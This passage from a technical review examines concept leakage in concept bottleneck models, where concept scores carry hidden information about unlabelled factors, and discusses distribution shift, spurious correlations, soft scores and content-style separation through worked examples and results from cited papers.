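In both tests, the final classifier learned from the shifted data. The parity classifier was trained on the same eight digits it was tested on, and the position classifier was trained on moved shapes. Only the encoder had to generalise to a new distribution, because it was frozen before it received any of these inputs.

Like other probes, the tests therefore do not show that an ordinary CBM would use the information. Suppose a hospital trains a complete CBM on X-rays from one machine and then buys another. The scores may now reveal which machine took each X-ray, but the label predictor has not learned to use that information, so it would not gain the surprising accuracy that revealed the leak in the two tests. It may still make mistakes, because the scores have changed in ways it did not learn to handle.

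The tests more closely resemble reuse of the encoder. If another hospital takes the frozen encoder and fits a new label predictor to its own patients, that predictor can use any information in the scores about factors that were constant at the first hospital. Users would then read the weight on "bone spur" as evidence about bone spurs, when part of that weight reflects the machine or the patient's build.

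### Disentangled encoders on unfamiliar combinations

Whether real encoders become less invariant on unfamiliar inputs is an empirical question. Marconato and colleagues concluded from the digit test that disentanglement alone does not prevent leakage, although it might be expected to help because each learned variable should respond to at most one factor. GlanceNets use a training method intended to encourage disentanglement, but in the moved-shape test the autoencoder variant leaked more than the CBM, possibly because it also has to reconstruct each picture. If the training positions varied slightly around the centre, recording that variation would have reduced its reconstruction error.

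Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) had already found, in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, that disentanglement gives little protection. They trained autoencoders on sets of pictures that lacked certain combinations of factors, and distinguished three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, the training set lacked one small block of combinations, such as large ellipses at certain angles in one corner. In the next, it lacked a whole range, such as all squares on the right, although it had squares on the left and other shapes on the right. In the hardest, which they call extrapolation, it had no shapes on the right. The moved-shape test is closest to extrapolation.

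The models reconstructed the missing pictures only at the easiest level, regardless of how disentangled the models were. One experiment encouraged disentanglement by having the models change a single property of a picture, for example by giving it the shape from another picture. The table gives disentanglement on a scale where 1 is perfect. The error is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower for better pictures.

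| What the training set lacked | Disentanglement | Error on training pictures | Error on missing pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small block of combinations | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
| A whole range of combinations | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| Part of a factor's range | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

These errors appear in the pictures a model produces, so the decoder, which draws them, could be at fault, whereas concept leakage depends only on the encoder. *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) therefore examined the encoders' outputs directly. Even in highly disentangled models, the encoder put unfamiliar combinations in the wrong place, usually closer to combinations it had seen. For example, when squares had never appeared on the right, models tended to reproduce the position correctly but draw another shape, such as an ellipse.

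In the experiment most relevant to CBMs, Montero and colleagues trained encoders without a decoder, using squared error to predict the true value of every factor. Concept encoders are trained this way when all factors have labels. The encoders failed in the same way, with outputs that varied more for unfamiliar combinations and shifted towards familiar combinations. Montero and colleagues did not measure leakage, but the connection is fairly direct. If a square's shape score changes when the square moves to the right, the score carries information about position.

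The failures depended on how the factors combine in the image. Models handled new pairings of floor colour and wall colour well, because each colour affects its own pixels. Shape and position both affect the same pixels, so the encoder has to learn how they interact. By this account, the moved-shape test is a hard case, and a CBM might leak much less if the factor that starts to vary affects a separate part of the image. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* cites these experiments to explain the moved-shape result, but it also accepts that leakage can occur on familiar inputs.

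Later work on many more models found a similar pattern. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 image models to predict labelled factors on six datasets, including dSprites. Almost every model was perfect on combinations of factor values that appeared in training. Accuracy generally fell as the test images shared fewer factor values with the nearest training images, and no model generalised properly to values absent from its training data.

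That last result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because a prediction counted as correct only if every factor was right. A model can hardly predict a position that was absent from its training labels, but it might still have recognised the shape. The decline on new combinations of familiar values is better evidence that the models confuse one factor with another. The same researchers also designed networks that improved accuracy by 23.43% over their baselines, so better architecture can reduce the problem.

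Some papers from 2026 treat the failure of disentanglement as established, but add little new evidence about encoders. *Support Operation Factorization* (2026) cites Montero and colleagues for this failure. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) also cites them, and calls the relationship between disentanglement and generalisation unclear. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports a new experiment with image generators. Replacing the part that encodes the requested concepts with a more disentangled one only marginally improved accuracy on new combinations. The remaining errors could come from the generator, so this is weak evidence about whether the encoder's outputs were sound.

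Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, approached the question from the other side, asking what an encoder must be like if it does succeed. They considered yes/no concepts and linear classifiers trained on the encoder's output z. They required the classifiers to be correct on every combination of concepts after training on only some of them, and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they had learned from. They proved that z must then be a sum with one part for each concept:

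z = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + u_k(c_k)

Changes to different concepts must also move z in perpendicular directions. If position were one of these concepts, moving a shape would not change a score that measures only the shape direction, so the score would not leak position. Disentanglement on the training data does not guarantee this, because the sum must also hold for unfamiliar combinations.

Uselis and colleagues found only part of this structure in three families of large image encoders, CLIP, SigLIP and DINO. Encoders with more of it tended to do better on unseen combinations. When a previously fixed factor starts to vary, a CBM built on one of these encoders would probably leak less than the small networks in the 2022 tests, but nobody in this line of work has measured that directly.

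## How spurious correlations put hidden information into concept scores

In the moved-shape test, position stayed constant during training, so the concept loss neither favoured nor penalised an encoder that used it. Most hidden factors do vary in training data, and many are correlated with the concepts. The concept loss favours an encoder that uses these correlated factors because they help predict the concept labels.

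### Three correlations and their causes

A spurious correlation between two variables usually arises because they have a common cause. In data for concept-based classifiers, such a correlation can link a concept to an unlabelled factor, an unlabelled factor to the label, or one concept to another.

In bird photographs, the concept "webbed feet" is correlated with water in the background because the species determines both the bird's feet and where photographers find it. The water usually has no label, but an encoder can reduce its concept loss by detecting it, and the "webbed feet" score then carries information about the background. This can happen even in independent training, where the encoder never receives the species label.

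An unlabelled factor can be linked to the label. Suppose a specialist clinic treats the most severe arthritis and has its own X-ray machine. The clinic is then a common cause of high grades and of how the images look. If the machine were unrelated to the ten findings, training on concept labels alone would not lead an encoder to record it. Joint training could, because it also trains the encoder on the label loss. The link also makes leaked information useful, because a score that reveals the machine can help the label predictor only if the machine helps predict the grade. In practice the links occur together, since knees with severe arthritis also have more findings.

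Concepts are also often correlated with each other. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2024) notes that birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails, and that patients with lung lesions tend to be on support devices. The likely common causes are species and serious illness, respectively. An encoder may learn to detect grey wings and use them to predict grey tails, so that the tail score carries information about the wings. Such correlations can also be useful, and Raman and colleagues designed an algorithm that uses them during interventions, so that when a user confirms "white body", this also helps determine whether "black body" applies.

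### A worked example

Let C be the concept "webbed feet" and H the hidden factor "water in the background". Each is present in half of the training images, and in 90% of the images they are either both present or both absent. The water is easy to see, but the feet are hard to make out, so the visual evidence for C is right only 80% of the time. Assume that errors in this evidence are independent of the water.

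The best concept predictor adds the log-odds from the two sources. The background contributes ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197 and the feet contribute ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386, each positive if it points to webbed feet and negative if not.

| Water in the background | Feet look webbed | Score | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +3.583 | 0.97 |
| Yes | No | +0.811 | 0.69 |
| No | Yes | −0.811 | 0.31 |
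| No | No | −3.583 | 0.03 |

The evidence from the feet never outweighs the evidence from the water, so the sign of the score always equals H. This predictor gets the concept right in 90% of training images, compared with 80% for a predictor that ignores the water.

Now suppose C and H become independent, with each still present half the time. The encoder does not change.

| | In training | After the correlation disappears |
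|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy of the predictor above | 90% | 50% |
| Concept accuracy of a predictor that ignores H | 80% | 80% |
| Information about H in the score | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information about H in the true concept | 0.531 bits | 0 bits |
| Leaked information about H | 0.469 bits | 1 bit |

In training, the true concept C carries 0.531 bits about H, because predicting H from C has a 10% chance of error, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The score determines H exactly, so it already leaks those 0.469 bits in training, even though its concept accuracy looks excellent. The leakage therefore comes from the correlation and is only exposed by the distribution shift, whereas Marconato and colleagues treat the shift itself as central. The remedy of rejecting unfamiliar inputs is also in question, because all four combinations of feet and water occur in training and it would miss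 the change.

If the feet are easier to see, so that the visual evidence is right 95% of the time, that evidence contributes 2.944 and outweighs the water. The sign of the score then depends only on the visual evidence for the feet, and concept accuracy is 95% both before and after the correlation disappears. But the possible scores are ±5.141 and ±0.747, and each one still identifies the background. Rounding would remove the leak here, but not in the original example, where the rounded score is H.

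### Birds on the wrong backgrounds

Koh and colleagues built a dataset called TravelingBirds to test what happens when a spurious correlation disappears. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of a place. They gave each species its own randomly chosen type of place in training, then shuffled the pairings for testing. Black-billed cuckoos, for example, moved from forest paths to coffee shops.

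On the shuffled backgrounds, the ordinary network got the species wrong 62.7% of the time, the joint and independent CBMs 48.2%, and the sequential CBM 49.6%. The ordinary network had been the most accurate of the four on the original photographs, so it depended more on the background than the CBMs did. The CBMs still made at least twice as many mistakes as on the original photographs. They also got about 7% of the concepts wrong, or roughly eight of the 112 attributes per bird, up from about four. Pasting makes every picture somewhat unnatural, so the shuffling may not explain the whole increase in errors.

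Koh and colleagues attribute the CBMs' advantage to each concept being shared by several species and so appearing on several backgrounds. If 40 of 200 equally common species have an attribute, its correlation with any one of their backgrounds is only about 0.14, whereas the correlation between a species and its own background is 1. This would make the shortcut harder to learn but would not remove it. The training background determines the species, and all training birds of a species have the same concept labels, so an encoder could predict every concept perfectly by memorising which backgrounds go with which attributes. Koh and colleagues warn that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily make a model more robust.

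*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer models, using one version with all 112 concepts and another with an incomplete list. On pictures that kept the training backgrounds, the best existing models were CEM and IntCEM, a variant of CEM trained to respond well to interventions. The paper's own model, MixCEM, lets through less extra image information when its concept predictions are uncertain, and it performed about as well.

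The ranking changed when the backgrounds no longer matched:

- With the complete concept list and no interventions, probabilistic CBMs, which also estimate how uncertain each concept is, did best in the main comparison. Standard CBMs and hybrid CBMs also beat MixCEM.
- With the incomplete list, MixCEM did best. Once all available concepts had their correct values, it was more than ten percentage points more accurate than IntCEM.

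After interventions, only MixCEM and IntCEM consistently did at least as well as a classifier given the corrected concepts alone.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that probabilistic CBMs did well because they represent each concept by the same fixed vectors for every image, which leaves less room for information about the background. That would also explain the standard CBMs' results but not the hybrid CBMs', since hybrid CBMs pass the label predictor extra numbers that no concept label constrains. The proposal is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate this effect. Neither TravelingBirds study measured how much the concept scores reveal about the background, so the link to leakage is inferred from the errors.

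A spurious correlation can also harm a CBM without leakage, if the factor behind it is one of the named concepts. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes tests on Waterbirds, an older dataset with two classes (waterbirds and landbirds) and two backgrounds (water and land), using concepts that included the background. When the researchers retrained two kinds of CBM on the background concepts alone, accuracy on the worst groups fell by 7.5 to 11.7 points, while accuracy on the groups typical of training hardly changed. Bird concepts alone were enough for robust classification. A user of such a model can see that "aquatic background" has a large weight, and a developer can remove the concept and retrain, but neither is possible when the same information is hidden in the score for "webbed feet".

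### Varying the correlation between concepts

In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) generated 10,000 images for each dataset, each showing two to four solid objects, with six shapes as the concepts. They varied how often a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) appeared together, then tested the encoders on images where the two shapes were uncorrelated.

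The encoders recognised the torus well at every level of correlation. Accuracy on the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at a lower correlation when there was less training data. This fits the worked example if the torus is H and the icosphere is C. When each shape appears in half the images, a correlation of 0.9 means that both are present or both are absent in 95% of images. The torus then predicts the label "icosphere" better than the icosphere itself does if the network recognises the icosphere less than 95% reliably. With less training data, the network recognises the icosphere less reliably, so a weaker correlation is enough to make the torus the better predictor. The worked example also suggests that soft scores could leak at correlations well below 0.9, but Heidemann and colleagues measured only accuracy.

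They repeated the experiment with all 15 pairs of shapes at a correlation of 1. The table gives four of them.

| Pair that always appeared together in training | Accuracy on unrelated test images |
|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | Torus 99.5%, icosphere 43.1% |
| Torus and cube | Torus 100%, cube 44.0% |
| Cone and cylinder | Cone 98.5%, cylinder 44.5% |
| Sphere and cube | Sphere 78.4%, cube 66.1% |

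With a perfect correlation, the two concepts have identical labels on every training image, so the encoder cannot learn from the labels which shape is which. It usually learned the more distinctive shape and used it for both concepts. The correlation also had side effects on concepts outside the pair. When the cube always appeared with the torus, accuracy on the cylinder fell to 77.2%. The researchers suspect that cubes and cylinders share visual features that the network no longer learned. Training a separate network for each concept reduced most of these side effects, which supports that explanation.

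An ordinary test set did not reveal the problem, because it had the same correlation as the training set. Three other checks revealed it: removing a shape from the image, examining which pixels influenced the shape's score, and comparing accuracy on images with both or neither of the shapes against accuracy on images with only one. On real bird photographs, the accuracy gap in the last check grew as the correlation between two attributes approached 1 or −1. In one photograph, the model still confidently predicted the bill's colour, length and shape after the researchers removed the bill.

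*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. If enough other concepts predict a concept well, a predictor can have low error without ever using the concept's own visual evidence. Its error depends on how often each link between concepts fails and how many images the links cover. For example, if nearly all red fruit in the data are circular and nearly all other fruit are not, an encoder can score well on "circular fruit" by detecting only redness. The result shows that such a predictor exists, and the experiments with shapes show that training can produce one.

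Giving more weight to images that break the correlation helps somewhat. At a correlation of 0.94 between torus and icosphere, Heidemann and colleagues raised icosphere accuracy from 71.9% to 80.6% by multiplying the loss by 14 on images with only one of the two shapes. This method needs labels for both correlated variables, so it cannot be applied directly to an unlabelled background. It also needs images that break the correlation, which do not exist at a correlation of 1.

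### Correlations that come from the concept labels

People who annotate images can introduce correlations of their own. Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, consider a hidden variable u, such as the lighting, that affects both the image and the concept label. They write the concept label as

c = d + h(u)

where d is the part that depends on the species and h(u) is the effect of the hidden variable. In one bird photograph, the colour of the scene and its reflections led an annotator to mark a pelagic cormorant's back as definitely green. The average for that species, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.12. An encoder trained on such labels learns to report the lighting along with the bird. In simulations with a known u, this bias did not vanish as the number of training examples grew, because every new example had the same correlation.

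Their remedy is to replace each concept label with its average for the species, which removes the effect of u if u is unrelated to the species. On the bird photographs, this raised the share of images for which the model's top five guesses included the correct species from 39.5% to 49.3%. The assumption that u is unrelated to the species would fail for TravelingBirds, where the background depends entirely on the species. Averaging also discards real differences between birds of the same species, such as those between males and females.

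Species-level labels cause a further problem because they make every concept a function of the species. Koh and colleagues obtained such labels by majority vote, and much later work has used the same labels. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that these labels agree with the original annotations of individual images on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. For instance, a bird's legs may be hidden in an image, but the species-level label still gives their colour. Koh and colleagues' models matched the species-level labels on about 97% of concepts. An encoder that relied only on visible attributes might exceed 82%, because some of the disagreement comes from careless annotators, but 97% is hard to explain unless the encoder also infers attributes from the species.

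Saralajew and colleagues then tested where information about species enters the concept scores. They restricted the network so that it computed each score from a small patch of the image instead of the whole image. A probe's accuracy at predicting species from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, while a classifier given the original yes/no annotations of each image reached 37.5%. Most of the extra information therefore came from combining evidence across the image. Also training the network on the species label raised the probe's accuracy again and made the concept predictions worse.

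With species-level labels, however, the scores for wing, body and tail concepts often relied on patches showing the head. The head can be enough to identify the species, and the species determines the tail label. This is the case of 100% agreement in the worked example, where even very good evidence about the tail does not improve the prediction of its label.

Some tests cannot detect such a shortcut. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) trained several CBMs separately and then exchanged their concept encoders and label predictors. If a model has a private code in its scores, another model's label predictor should be unable to use it. In an artificial task with little weight on the concept loss, accuracy fell to chance after the exchange. On the bird photographs with full concept labels, it fell by less than one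 point. This small drop is good evidence against private codes, but two encoders trained on the same correlated data can learn the same shortcut, and exchanging them would change little. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) acknowledges that the field still lacks a systematic way to tell whether a model has learned a concept as intended or through a spurious correlation.

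### Whether this is a special problem for concept models

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* objects that shortcuts are not unique to concept models. Any neural network can exploit a spurious correlation, and much research already exists on making networks robust to them. Treating shortcuts as a form of leakage could obscure their real origin and keep concept researchers from drawing on that work.

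The objection is right about where the hidden information comes from. The encoder in the worked example is an ordinary classifier that predicts "webbed feet", and it would use the water whether or not a label predictor came after it. Results on TravelingBirds suggest that concepts can make a network less dependent on the background. The objection also seems right about remedies, since giving more weight to examples that break a correlation is a standard robustness method.

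But unlike an ordinary network that relies on water, a CBM displays a score named "webbed feet", which misleads a user who reads it as a reason for the label. Saralajew and colleagues add that interventions lose their meaning, because the label predictor has learned to use the score as evidence of something else. Suppose the label in the worked example is whether the background is water. The CBM predicts it perfectly from the sign of the score, before and after the correlation disappears. If a user then replaces every score with the correct value for webbed feet, label accuracy falls to 90% on the training distribution and to 50% after the shift.

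## Leakage without any distribution shift

The webbed-feet score leaked before any distribution shift, but only because webbed feet and water were correlated in the training data. Mahinpei and colleagues argued that a soft score can leak without a shift or a correlation, because it records how far an input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no".

### Scores as distances from a boundary

A concept encoder divides the possible inputs into a region where the concept is present and a region where it is absent. The soft score usually rises or falls with distance from the boundary, so it indicates roughly where an input lies as well as whether the concept is present. Similarly, knowing which side of a road a house is on narrows down its location only a little, but knowing its side of two crossing roads and its exact distance from each is enough to find it on a map. A label predictor that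 receives many soft scores can likewise recover much of what distinguishes one input from another.

In their simplest demonstration, Mahinpei and colleagues used three groups of 300 points in a plane, one group for each concept. The line between positive and negative labels cut across the groups. A network given the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. The researchers then trained an encoder on the concepts alone, froze it, and trained a label predictor on its three scores. This predictor reached 95.9%, close to the 99.3% of a network given the points' coordinates. A plot of the scores showed the original arrangement of points, only mildly distorted.

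The amount of leakage depended partly on whether the scores went through a sigmoid function, which squeezes large values together. Adding the sigmoid lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 89.5%, with the same data and concepts.

Their next experiment used concepts with no meaning. The training and test sets both contained handwritten 0s, 1s, 6s and 7s in equal numbers, and the label was parity. To make a concept, the researchers gave every pixel a random weight between 0 and 1, added up the weighted brightness of each image, and marked the concept as present if the total was below a random threshold. They trained the encoder on these concepts without the parity labels. The table gives the accuracy of parity predictions, averaged over ten runs. Guessing would give 50%.

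| Number of random concepts | From yes/no values | From soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.76% | 59.16% |
| 2 | 65.31% | 71.57% |
| 5 | 72.19% | 80.62% |
| 10 | 73.29% | 82.69% |
| 50 | 78.18% | 89.68% |
| 100 | 78.27% | 92.39% |

With 100 concepts, the soft scores were 14 points ahead and not far below the 99% of a network given the pixels. The training and test images came from the same distribution, so distribution shift cannot explain this.

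The concepts are less varied than "random" suggests. All the weights are positive, so each concept roughly means "this image has less ink than a certain amount". Handwritten 1s and 7s tend to have less ink than 0s and 6s, which probably explains why the yes/no values help at all and why they stop helping at about 78%. Because the concepts are so similar, their yes/no values convey little beyond the amount of ink. The exact weighted sums still reveal the rest of the information, because the weights differ slightly from one concept to another.

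Soft scores need not encode the distribution of the data, though Mahinpei and colleagues write that they do so "unavoidably". Each random concept is an exact function of the pixels, so an encoder that learned it perfectly would output only 0s and 1s, and its soft scores would contain no more information than the true values. The extra accuracy comes from the intermediate values that real networks output. Leakage is harder to avoid when it is unclear from the image whether the concept is present. Even a perfect encoder would then output a probability that depends on the rest of the image, such as the 0.69 for webbed feet when the feet look unwebbed but there is water behind them.

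### Two concepts that do the work of three

In the random-concept experiment, the encoder was trained without the label. Mahinpei and colleagues also tested joint training, on artificial data with three independent numbers x, y and z. Each concept indicates whether one of the numbers is positive, and the label is "yes" if at least two of them are. The model receives seven quantities computed from the numbers.

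Suppose only the concepts for x and y are available. Half the time they agree, which determines the label. Otherwise the label depends on z, which x and y do not help to predict. The best possible accuracy from the two true concepts is therefore 75%. The best possible AUC, which is the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, is 0.875. A network trained on the true values reached exactly these figures, but a jointly trained CBM with only these two concepts reached an AUC of 0.999.

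The missing information had entered both scores. The score for x alone predicted whether z was positive with an AUC of 0.75, and the score for y did so with 0.74, although 0.5 would be expected for independent concepts. Two changes that might have helped did not stop this:

- Labelling all three concepts reduced the figures to 0.64 and 0.66. A complete concept list therefore lowered the leakage without removing it.
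- Adding a third, unlabelled score to hold the missing concept gave 0.68 and 0.69. The extra score did not reliably learn the sign of z, and in some runs it also picked up information about x and y.

The 2022 argument does not easily explain this result, because the hidden factor varied throughout training and was independent of both labelled concepts. The training and test data also had the same distribution. The likely cause is the label loss, which falls if the scores include information about z.

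### Decorrelated scores and hard scores

Making overlapping scores uncorrelated does not always stop them from leaking. Concept whitening uses a network layer that decorrelates its outputs and rotates them so that each named concept has its own output. Mahinpei and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits from 1 to 6, where the label was whether the digit was less than 4. They assigned outputs to "is 1" and "is 2" but left out "is 3". A separate network could then predict any of the three concepts from any single output with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 83% for always answering "no", so the outputs contained much more information than they should have.

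One reason is that uncorrelated variables can still be dependent. If u is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then u and u² have zero correlation, even though u determines u². Another is that each output is a small grid of numbers, while the usual checks reduce the grid to a single number. However, the model also pools each grid into one number before predicting the label, so the separate network had more information than the model could use. The model's final weights are also suspect, because "is 1" and "is 2" matter equally for the label but had weights of 0.874 and 0.056.

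Rounding seems a more reliable cure, and *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* states that hard CBMs cannot leak "by definition". Mahinpei and colleagues disagree because their random concepts helped to predict parity even in yes/no form. But those yes/no values appear to be the concepts' true values, and information in the true values is not leakage.

A stronger objection is that an encoder's mistakes can follow a pattern, as with the webbed-feet score, which still reveals the background after rounding. A hard score can leak only if it is sometimes wrong, and then by at most one bit per yes/no concept. In practice the leakage may be small. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* reports CTL and ICL scores close to zero for hard CBMs on every dataset tested, although CTL can miss a leak that prediction errors offset.

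### Leakage as missing content-style separation

In 2023 Marconato, Passerini and Teso revised their own account. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* describes leakage as a lack of content-style separation, which can occur with or without a shift. "Content" means the factors that the scores should represent, and "style" means the other factors. Let V be the content, U the hidden style factors and M the scores. The scores separate content from style if, for any fixed content, changing the style does not affect them:

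p(M | do(V = v)) = p(M | do(V = v, U = u)) for every v and u

The notation do(V = v) means setting V to v by hand, regardless of what usually determines it. For example, if the scores should describe only shape, moving a square around the picture must not change their distribution.

The paper then defines leakage using a label Y that depends only on the hidden factors. One sets U by hand, so that it no longer has any connection with V, and compares the best predictor of Y that uses the scores with the best one that ignores them:

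L = max_q E[log q(Y | M)] − max_r E[log r(Y)]

Each term is the highest average log-probability that a predictor can give to the correct label. With logarithms to base 2, L is in bits. If the encoder always gives the same scores for the same image, L equals the mutual information I(M; Y).

Setting U by hand solves a problem in the 2022 account, where even a perfect score seemed to leak if its concept was correlated with a hidden factor. Suppose Y is whether the background contains water, and someone sets the background independently of the feet, with water and no water equally common. L is then zero for a perfect "webbed feet" score and one bit for the encoder that relied on the water.

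The paper proves two results about this quantity. Proposition 2 gives its limits:

I(M; Y) ≤ L ≤ I(U; Y)

The lower limit matters for encoders with random outputs, for which L can exceed I(M; Y). The upper limit means that the scores cannot contain more information about the label than the hidden factors do. By Proposition 3, L is zero if the scores separate content from style, because M then depends only on V, which is independent of U, and therefore of Y, after the intervention.

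The definition covers the moved shapes, because the encoder's scores changed with position.

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* also covers leakage without a distribution shift. Its example is a model that has to distinguish cats from dogs using only "has a tail" and "has fur", which most cats and dogs share. If the scores nevertheless distinguish them, some other property of the animals must be affecting the scores. The paper attributes this to a failure to separate the concepts from other properties, not to the use of real numbers for yes/no concepts. That seems right, because a real-valued score that depends only on the tail leaks nothing about the rest of the animal. But the explanation comes close to restating the problem. It describes what a leaking encoder lacks without explaining why training produces such encoders, whereas the soft-score account at least identifies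 how the information gets through.

The definition also doesn't cover most practical cases. It requires a label that depends only on hidden factors, but an arthritis grade, for example, depends on both the named findings and everything else in the X-ray. The conditional measure of Makonnen and colleagues applies directly to labels that depend on both.

### An inequality in the wrong direction

The paper draws a further conclusion from Proposition 2, that leakage can be zero only if the scores contain no information about the hidden factors. This would make L a convincing test, since a single label with zero leakage would clear the encoder. The argument relies on the following step:

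I(M; Y) ≥ I(M; U)

It cites the data-processing inequality, a standard result which implies that if Y is connected with M only through U, then M cannot reveal more about Y than about U. That is the situation here, because the label depends only on the hidden factors. The correct conclusion is therefore the reverse:

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; U)

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* still contains the error in the version that the journal *Entropy* published in November 2023. To see why it matters, suppose that a shape is equally likely to be in any of the four corners of a picture, and the label is whether it is on the left or the right. If the scores reveal only whether the shape is at the top or the bottom, they contain no information about the label, so L is zero. But they contain one bit of information about position, so someone who later reused the encoder to predict "top" or "bottom"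 would find a complete leak.

Propositions 2 and 3 do not depend on the faulty step, and the conclusion is easy to repair. If L is zero for every label that depends on the hidden factors, the scores contain no information about those factors after the intervention. Using the full set of hidden factors as the label is enough, because Y and U are then the same. In practice, a researcher can do this only for recorded factors.

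Even passing the repaired test does not establish content-style separation. Suppose a hard score for a concept is right 90% of the time in good light and 70% in poor light, with errors equally likely in both directions, and the concept is present in half of the images. The score is "yes" half the time in either light, so it carries no information about the lighting. But the score still depends on the lighting once the concept is fixed, so the encoder does not meet the definition of separation. Separation is therefore sufficient but not necessary for zero leakage in this sense.

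### What training leaves unconstrained

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* looks for causes in the model and its annotations. It identifies four:

- **Insufficient concept supervision.** When the weight λ on the concept loss is small, joint training can lower the label loss at the concepts' expense.
- **Over-expressive concept values.** The annotations are yes or no, but the scores are real numbers with room for more.
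- **An incomplete concept list.** The paper gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model may hide evidence of this in a score such as tumour grade.
- **A misspecified label predictor.** If the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, a linear predictor cannot compute it from the true values. Joint training then favours an encoder that works out the label itself and passes it on through the scores.

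The first two causes interact. In the paper's experiments, leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero, at a value that depended on the type of model. Raising λ helped less when the scores were logits than when they were probabilities. Above a λ of about 10, the models often learned the label poorly or started to leak more. More concept supervision therefore reduced leakage up to a point, contrary to the 2022 prediction that it would increase leakage, at least for these models and familiar inputs.

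*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* gives a more general reason. The concept loss trains each score to be sufficient for its concept, meaning that the concept can be recovered from the score. It does not train the score to be minimal, meaning that the score contains nothing else. For a score Zⱼ, a concept Cⱼ and an input X, a real bottleneck would also require

I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0

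so that anyone who knew the concept would learn nothing more about the input from the score. The paper proposes a training penalty to enforce this.

The usual loss for yes/no concepts does little to keep extra information out of the logits. A logit of 5 corresponds to a probability of 0.993, and a logit of 8 to 0.9997. Suppose that a concept is present and the encoder outputs 5 if the wall in the picture is red and 8 if it is blue. The loss is then less than 0.007 for either picture, but the logit records the wall's colour exactly. Squared error on the scores themselves is somewhat stricter, because only the true value gives zero loss. But a deviation of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the loss and can record the same colour. Because the loss depends on the size of the deviation and not on how much information it contains, the bottleneck constrains the encoder only very weakly.

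The paper measured how much the scores reveal about hidden factors beyond what the true concepts reveal. The table gives this as a share of each factor's total uncertainty. The first two factors are unrelated to the label.

| Hidden factor | Ordinary network | Standard CBM | Concept embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical axis of a robot arm | 11.3% | 7.4% | 15.5% |
| Orientation in 3dshapes | 42.7% | 20.6% | 40.9% |
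| Bird attributes left off the concept list | 3.8% | 3.8% | 3.9% |

The CBM kept less information about the two unrelated factors than the ordinary network did, but still kept a substantial amount. Those factors do not help predict the label, so the label loss did not train the CBM to encode them. The information seems to have remained because nothing removed it. On the bird photographs, the CBM kept as much information as the ordinary network. The percentages there are low for every model, perhaps because the listed attributes already reveal much about the missing ones.

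### Four ways to read the out-of-distribution claim

The claim that leakage is a failure of out-of-distribution generalisation could mean that a distribution shift is necessary for leakage, is sufficient for it, is one of its causes, or reveals it.

Leakage does not require a distribution shift. The experiments with random concepts and with three independent numbers, and the measurements in the table above, all show leakage on data like the training data. They cover both joint training and training without the label, so the result does not depend on one method. Marconato and colleagues effectively gave up the view that a shift is necessary when they extended their account to familiar inputs in 2023.

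A distribution shift is not sufficient for leakage either. Shapes can move without causing leakage if the encoder's scores ignore position, and some shifts, such as a larger share of severe cases, need not involve a hidden factor.

The claim that a shift is one cause of leakage is more defensible, but it should name the lack of variation in the training data as the cause, because a shift cannot alter an encoder that has finished training. Without that variation, training does not constrain how the encoder responds to a hidden factor. There is some evidence that this makes leakage worse. If the two corners in the moved-shape test were equally common, the CBM's scores removed at least 53% of the uncertainty about which corner the shape was in. The standard CBMs in the table removed 7% and 21% of the uncertainty about unrelated factors that had varied during training. The datasets and networks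 differ, and two opposite corners are easy to tell apart, so this comparison is only suggestive. A better test would train two encoders with the same labels, one on centred shapes and one on shapes in every position, and compare their leakage on the same pictures.

The idea that a shift reveals leakage best fits the webbed-feet example, because that leak existed before the correlation disappeared. The 2023 definition deliberately introduces such a change by setting the hidden factors. This intervention is a distribution shift if those factors were correlated with the concepts in training. If they were independent, as in the three-number experiment, the intervention need not change the distribution, and an ordinary test set is enough to expose the leak.

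The moved shapes fit this reading less well. While every shape was in the centre, the scores could not contain information about position, because position never varied. The trained encoder already responded to position, but its scores carried that information only once the shapes moved. A probe on held-out training images could have found information about water in the "webbed feet" score, but the dependence on position was undetectable in any test on centred shapes.

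## Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

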